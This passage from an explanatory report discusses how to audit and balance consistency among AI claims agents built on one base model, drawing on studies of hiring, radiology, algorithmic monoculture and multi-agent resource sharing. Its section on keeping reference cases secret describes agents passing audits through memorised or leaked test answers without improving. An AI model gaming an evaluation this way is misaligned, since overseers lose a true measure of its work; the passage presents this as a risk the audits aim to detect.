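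Few cases are enough to catch a large shift. In Sunkavalli's simulations, grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. If the change in payout varies between cases with a standard deviation of s, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ is roughly:

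n = 7.8 × (s/δ)²

With s = $300 and δ = $100, the insurer needs about 70 cases, slightly more than it has.

An agent needs a new entry test whenever someone edits its instructions, documents or tools. This includes edits that seem trivial, because it can be hard to tell whether new wording changes a rule. The test's 60 runs are also cheap. Sunkavalli's study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460. A claims agent that uses several tools will cost more per run, but even at 50 cents a run the entry test would cost $30. Agents with a memory can change without any edit, so they also need a test at regular intervals.

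### Keeping the reference cases secret

A builder who knows the reference cases can give an agent the right answers, perhaps without meaning to cheat. An agent may also retain a case from an earlier test. Either way, the agent will pass without being any better at new claims. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a testing programme NIST launched in July 2026 keeps its data away from model developers for a similar reason.

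The insurer can give builders a separate set of practice cases and replace some of the hidden test cases after every audit. If agents differ from the agreed answer on 1% of the old test cases but 8% of equally difficult new ones, the old cases have probably leaked.

It can also change one important fact in a known case, such as the date the leak began, so that the correct answer changes. An agent that has memorised the old answer will probably repeat it, but a wrong answer doesn't prove memorisation. When *InsClaimBench* changed facts like this, models that got the original amount right and judged every affected rule correctly still got 9% to 19% of the new amounts wrong.

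### Claims unlike any in the test

The intervals and pass rates above apply only to claims similar to the reference cases. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. The insurer can get that wider interval by resampling whole cases, but resampling only reuses the claims in the audit. If all 60 concern leaks, thefts and broken windows, resampling won't show how the agents handle smoke damage from a wildfire. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise states that its intervals don't cover other models, datasets or kinds of prompt.

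Agents that agree on familiar claims could still disagree on new ones if they reach their answers in different ways. Two agents might both deny a claim for a slow leak, one because the policy excludes gradual damage and the other because it misreads the policy as excluding all plumbing, and they would then disagree about a burst pipe. In *InsClaimBench*, models made the correct final decision but misjudged at least one rule in 48% to 67% of cases. The models judged the rules and made the decision in separate requests, so a wrong judgment may not have affected the decision. But the result is still a reason to doubt that a correct decision shows a correct understanding of the policy.

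The insurer can list the kinds of claim that its reference cases cover and have its software send anything else to a person. After a wildfire, for example, handlers would settle the first smoke claims themselves, and some of these could become new reference cases. The software will still send an agent any claim that looks ordinary but has an unusual feature, so the insurer also needs to send a sample of live claims to a second agent.

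## When consistency matters more than local fit

The tests so far count any departure from the agreed answer as an error. But some departures reflect local differences, such as higher repair prices on the coast, and a common rule that ignored them would produce consistent but incorrect payouts. How much freedom an insurer should give the people who build its agents depends on how much their departures reflect local knowledge, and on what the insurer owes to people with the same claim.

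### Accuracy and equal treatment

Accuracy and equal treatment are both reasons to want consistent payouts, and equal treatment matters even when nobody knows the right amount. Suppose two families have identical eight-year-old floors and the same policy, which doesn't say how much to deduct for wear. Ana's agent deducts 20% and Ben's deducts 60%. Neither family can prove that its payout is wrong, but one gets half as much as the other. A rule that deducted 60% from everyone would treat the families equally but might underpay them both, so equal treatment can't replace accuracy.

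The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a comparative view of fairness, which looks at how an algorithm assesses one person or group relative to another. But treating similar people differently may not always wrong them. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a lender that accepts one good borrower and refuses another just like the first has usually only chosen a poor tool for making money, and it has no duty to the second borrower to pursue profits efficiently.

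Creel and Hellman make exceptions. A decision-maker who has promised to use certain criteria, or invited people to rely on them, may wrong someone by departing from them. An insurance policy is a promise, so the families with the old floors have a stronger complaint than the borrower. Criminal courts are another exception because they have special duties of accuracy.

### A simple model of local fit

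Let c be the right payout for one kind of claim, averaged over all places. The right payout in a particular place is c + g, where the local difference g has mean zero and variance L. The local agent pays c + g + n, where n is noise with variance N.

An agent free to pay what it likes is wrong by n, so its mean squared error is N. A common rule that always pays c is wrong by g, so its mean squared error is L. The company could also pay c plus a share w of the agent's departure from c:

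mean squared error = (1 − w)²L + w²N

This is smallest when w = L/(L + N), where it equals LN/(L + N). Suppose L = 3 and N = 9, in squared hundreds of dollars.

| Arrangement | Mean squared error | Typical error | Noise between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free agents | 9 | $300 | $300 |
| Common rule | 3 | $173 | $0 |
| Best blend (w = 1/4) | 2.25 | $150 | $75 |

The blend is the most accurate, but it still leaves some noise. If the company counts noise twice, once as error and once as unequal treatment, the best share falls from 1/4 to 1/7. Noise then falls to about $43, while the typical error rises only to about $155, so in this example treatment becomes more equal with very little loss of accuracy.

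A common rule can give different answers in different places. If a regional price list accounted for two-thirds of L, a rule that used the list would have a mean squared error of 1, better than the blend without it. Reducing noise can also change which arrangement is best. If clearer instructions cut N from 9 to 2, free agents would do better than the original common rule.

The model assumes that noise is unrelated to the genuine local differences, that overpaying and underpaying by the same amount are equally bad, and that the common answer is right on average. If the common answer were $100 too low, the rule's mean squared error would rise from 3 to 4, and the best blend would give the agents a little more weight. N leaves out errors that all the agents share, so such errors would make free agents look better than they are.

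### Estimating L from later outcomes

Daily decisions show how far agents depart from the common answer, but not how much of the departure is knowledge. Later outcomes can separate the two. For each claim in a sample, the insurer calculates x, the agent's payout minus the common amount, and y, the actual repair cost minus the common amount. Then:

L = covariance of x and y

N = variance of x − L

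If the departures have a variance of 12, and each extra $100 from an agent goes with an extra $25 of actual cost, then L = 3 and N = 9. The slope, 0.25, is also the best share w. It remains the best even if the agents notice only part of the local difference, although the covariance would then understate L.

The repair cost must not depend on the payout. A family that receives $4,600 may hire a more expensive plumber than one that receives $2,900, which would make the agents seem better informed than they are. An independent surveyor's estimate avoids this and also covers refused claims, which may never produce an invoice. Once every agent follows the common rule, the insurer has no departures left to study, but it can keep learning by having agents record what they would have paid.

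### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used later outcomes to judge local discretion. They studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. They found that people hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, after allowing for differences between locations and periods. The longer stays were valuable because the median completed job lasted only 99 days, and the first several weeks went on paid training.

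Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone ahead of an applicant with a better rating. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

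Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew more than it measured, those who did so more often should have made better hires. When a manager hired a red as an exception and hired the passed-over applicants in a later month, the greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. The managers did not seem to be trading length of stay for productivity. Where the firms measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

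The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. But the result held in groups with at least as many greens as hires, where it is less likely that every green had turned the job down. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that firms should forbid exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's own information may be worth more in skilled jobs.

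### Radiologists with different skills

Evidence from radiology shows how a uniform threshold can do harm. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied how radiologists in the US veterans' health system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Patients reached radiologists almost at random, and later records helped to show which cases the radiologists had missed. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed it, so the result suggests that some were worse at recognising it. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses, and the researchers calculated that improving skill would do more good than uniform guidelines.

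A less skilled reader often has good reason to be cautious. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and missing a case does six times as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose also that one reader recognises every case, while another can't tell which patients have pneumonia.

| Reader and policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader, flags 20 patients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
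| Unskilled reader, flags everyone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Unskilled reader, must flag only 20 | 16 | 16 | 112 |

Making the second reader flag as many patients as the first reduces their disagreement from 80 patients to 32 but raises the harm from 80 to 112.

Custom agents on one base model can also differ in skill, for example if only some of them have a repair-cost database. In the model of local fit, skilled agents have a lower N, so no single share w suits every agent. With L = 3, the best share is 3/4 for an agent with N = 1 and 1/10 for one with N = 27. The insurer should give every agent the database before it sets a common threshold. Having the agents discuss each claim may not be a good substitute. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that AI teams tended to average expert and non-expert views instead of giving the expert more weight, and that larger teams did this more.

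### Rules, standards and individual cases

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "accept photographs for items worth up to $500", specifies in advance what to accept, while a standard, such as "require reasonable proof", leaves that judgment to whoever applies it. Rules suit decisions that come up thousands of times, because a rule only has to be written once, while a standard has to be interpreted in every case. Rules also help people plan, because a customer who knows the limit can keep the right receipts.

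The argument for standards is that nobody can foresee every case. A family may have excellent photographs of a $510 rug but have lost the receipt in the fire that destroyed it. AI agents strengthen this argument in one respect, since they can examine a long file with little effort. But Ana's agent and Ben's may still interpret "reasonable proof" differently. The company could keep the standard, attach examples decided by experienced handlers, and audit whether the agents apply it the same way.

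People may also object that a rule treats them as members of a category instead of as individuals. The objection is serious if the alternative is someone who considers their circumstances. But Ben's instruction to distrust photographs also puts people in a category, and it reflects Ben's views rather than anything about them. A claimant with unusual circumstances needs a way to explain them to someone with the authority to act. The insurer can let any agent refer such a claim to a person, giving a written reason, and compare how often each agent does so.

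Critics of rigid sentencing guidelines objected that they treated different cases as if they were alike. For a courier and the owner of the same package of drugs, the sentence calculation starts from the same quantity, though most people would blame the owner more. Judges' average sentences moved closer together under the binding guidelines, but this doesn't show that the sentences fitted the defendants. Defenders can reply that a rule can take account of more facts, such as each person's role in the crime. This is a good reply where officials can define and check those facts, but that is much harder with remorse, and each added fact gives lawyers something new to dispute.

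### One rule that rejects the same person everywhere

Suppose an insurer's agents each wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims. If their errors are independent, someone with a valid claim who can try three agents has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If the agents share the same errors, every agent refuses the same 10% of valid claims. The error rate on the first attempt is the same in both cases, but when errors are shared, trying another agent doesn't help the people who were wrongly refused.

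Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when many decision-makers repeat them. One employer who dislikes purple shoelaces does an applicant little harm, because other employers won't care. But if many employers use the same algorithm, the same arbitrary feature can shut that applicant out of much of the job market. Creel and Hellman recommend disrupting this uniformity, but note that buying from different companies may not be enough if the companies train their algorithms on similar data.

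There is some evidence of such exclusion. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the rate of rejection by every company closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

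The vendor trained separate models on different employers' staff, which gave applicants some protection against being rejected everywhere. In a simulation in which everyone applied for all 1,746 positions, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. But few people can apply for that many. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would need 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study didn't test who would have done the jobs well, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

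Using different language models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed a quarter of them. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that discrimination used to vary greatly between firms, so a widely shared model could expose the same demographic groups to rejection across the labour market.

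A shared algorithm can also lead to worse hires overall when firms compete for the same people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for a broad class of ranking errors, an algorithm can be accurate enough that both firms will choose it, even though their combined hires would be better if both used their own staff's rankings. This happens because the second firm hires the next person on the same list instead of using an independent ranking.

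Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a list becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 if both rely on their staff. Sharing the algorithm gives the higher total once it ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

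The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that shared advice seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Insurance claims don't involve this loss, since paying one family doesn't use up another family's payout. But high overall welfare doesn't help a person whom every firm rejects.

The best argument for a common rule is that variation among agents is a poor substitute for an appeals process. It helps claimants who know to try again, while others lose valid claims that a different agent might have approved. The insurer should instead send appeals to a person who can question the rule, or at least to a separate system with a different base model and different sources of evidence.

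### When agents share a limited resource

After a storm, an insurer's agents may all try to book the same few emergency plumbers, so each agent's decision affects what the others can offer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of problem in 77 scenarios with five AI models. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages.

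| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: successful bookings | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The reasons differed between settings. Many agents in large teams that shared a computing budget never acted, while agents making group bookings often completed an order before another agent's message reached them.

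In these results, a single agent wasn't always better than many, and giving agents common priorities mattered more than replacing them with one agent. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent not to send urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams, above the coordinator's 84.3%. With a computing budget and four or eight users, teams also beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to put the most valuable work first.

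Identical behaviour can make agents worse at sharing a resource. Paliskara and colleagues measured this sharing, not whether agents would decide the same case alike, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In one experiment, groups of nine agents did best when at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. Giving the agents in a group different numbers, instead of the same one, barely changed the overall share that chose A, but it mixed the choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups then completed all their jobs. The storm-hit insurer needs one rule for which homes are most urgent and a way to stop every agent from calling the same plumber.

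### Four decisions

The balance between consistency and local fit depends on the decision. Four questions help to set it.

| Decision | Do people have a claim to equal treatment? | Can the organisation name and check local differences? | Can it reverse errors? | Does variety teach anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit entitlement | Yes, usually in law | Mostly, such as rent and household size | Partly, through back pay | Little |
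| Insurance price | Yes, for customers with the same risk | Often, from later claims | Usually at renewal | Yes, if the insurer plans it |
| Treatment choice | Yes, to the same quality of care | Only partly | Often not | Yes, if doctors record outcomes |
| Sales message | Only to honest facts and terms | Yes, from responses | Usually | Yes, quickly |

The case for a common rule is very strong when agents decide claims for a benefit. Two neighbours with the same rent and income have the same entitlement, whichever official's agent reads their forms. The rule can account for regional rents, so local offices don't need their own versions. Back pay can correct a wrong refusal, but it can't restore a home that the applicant has lost in the meantime. The agency should therefore lock the rule, have a person check refusals with severe consequences, and make appeals independent of the agent that refused.

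An insurer can let prices vary more between agents because a customer can go to a competitor, though this protects customers less if competitors use similar models. The insurer could sensibly use a common price table that includes known risks such as flooding, and let agents depart from it slightly if they explain why. It could then use later claims to judge how much weight those departures deserve. If the insurer wants to learn from different prices, it should vary them at random within a narrow and lawful range, because differences between builders' agents also reflect which customers each one serves.

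Patients are equally entitled to good care, but differences in their scans, other illnesses and wishes can justify different treatments. Making doctors treat or test the same share of patients could leave the main problem unsolved. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* separates how readily doctors order scans from how well they choose whom to scan, and finds that scanning the wrong patients causes far larger losses than scanning too many. A hospital should standardise the questions that agents ask and require a second opinion before irreversible treatment, then leave the choice to the patient and the doctor. It can learn from comparing outcomes only if the patients are similar or a trial assigns treatments at random.

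Sales messages need the least consistency. Customers are not entitled to the same greeting, and a company can try ten versions and keep the best within weeks. Requiring a single approved message would prevent this testing and give every customer the same dull opening. The company should still keep product facts, prices and terms the same across messages. An agent that offers one customer a discount has made a pricing decision, so the company's pricing rules should apply.
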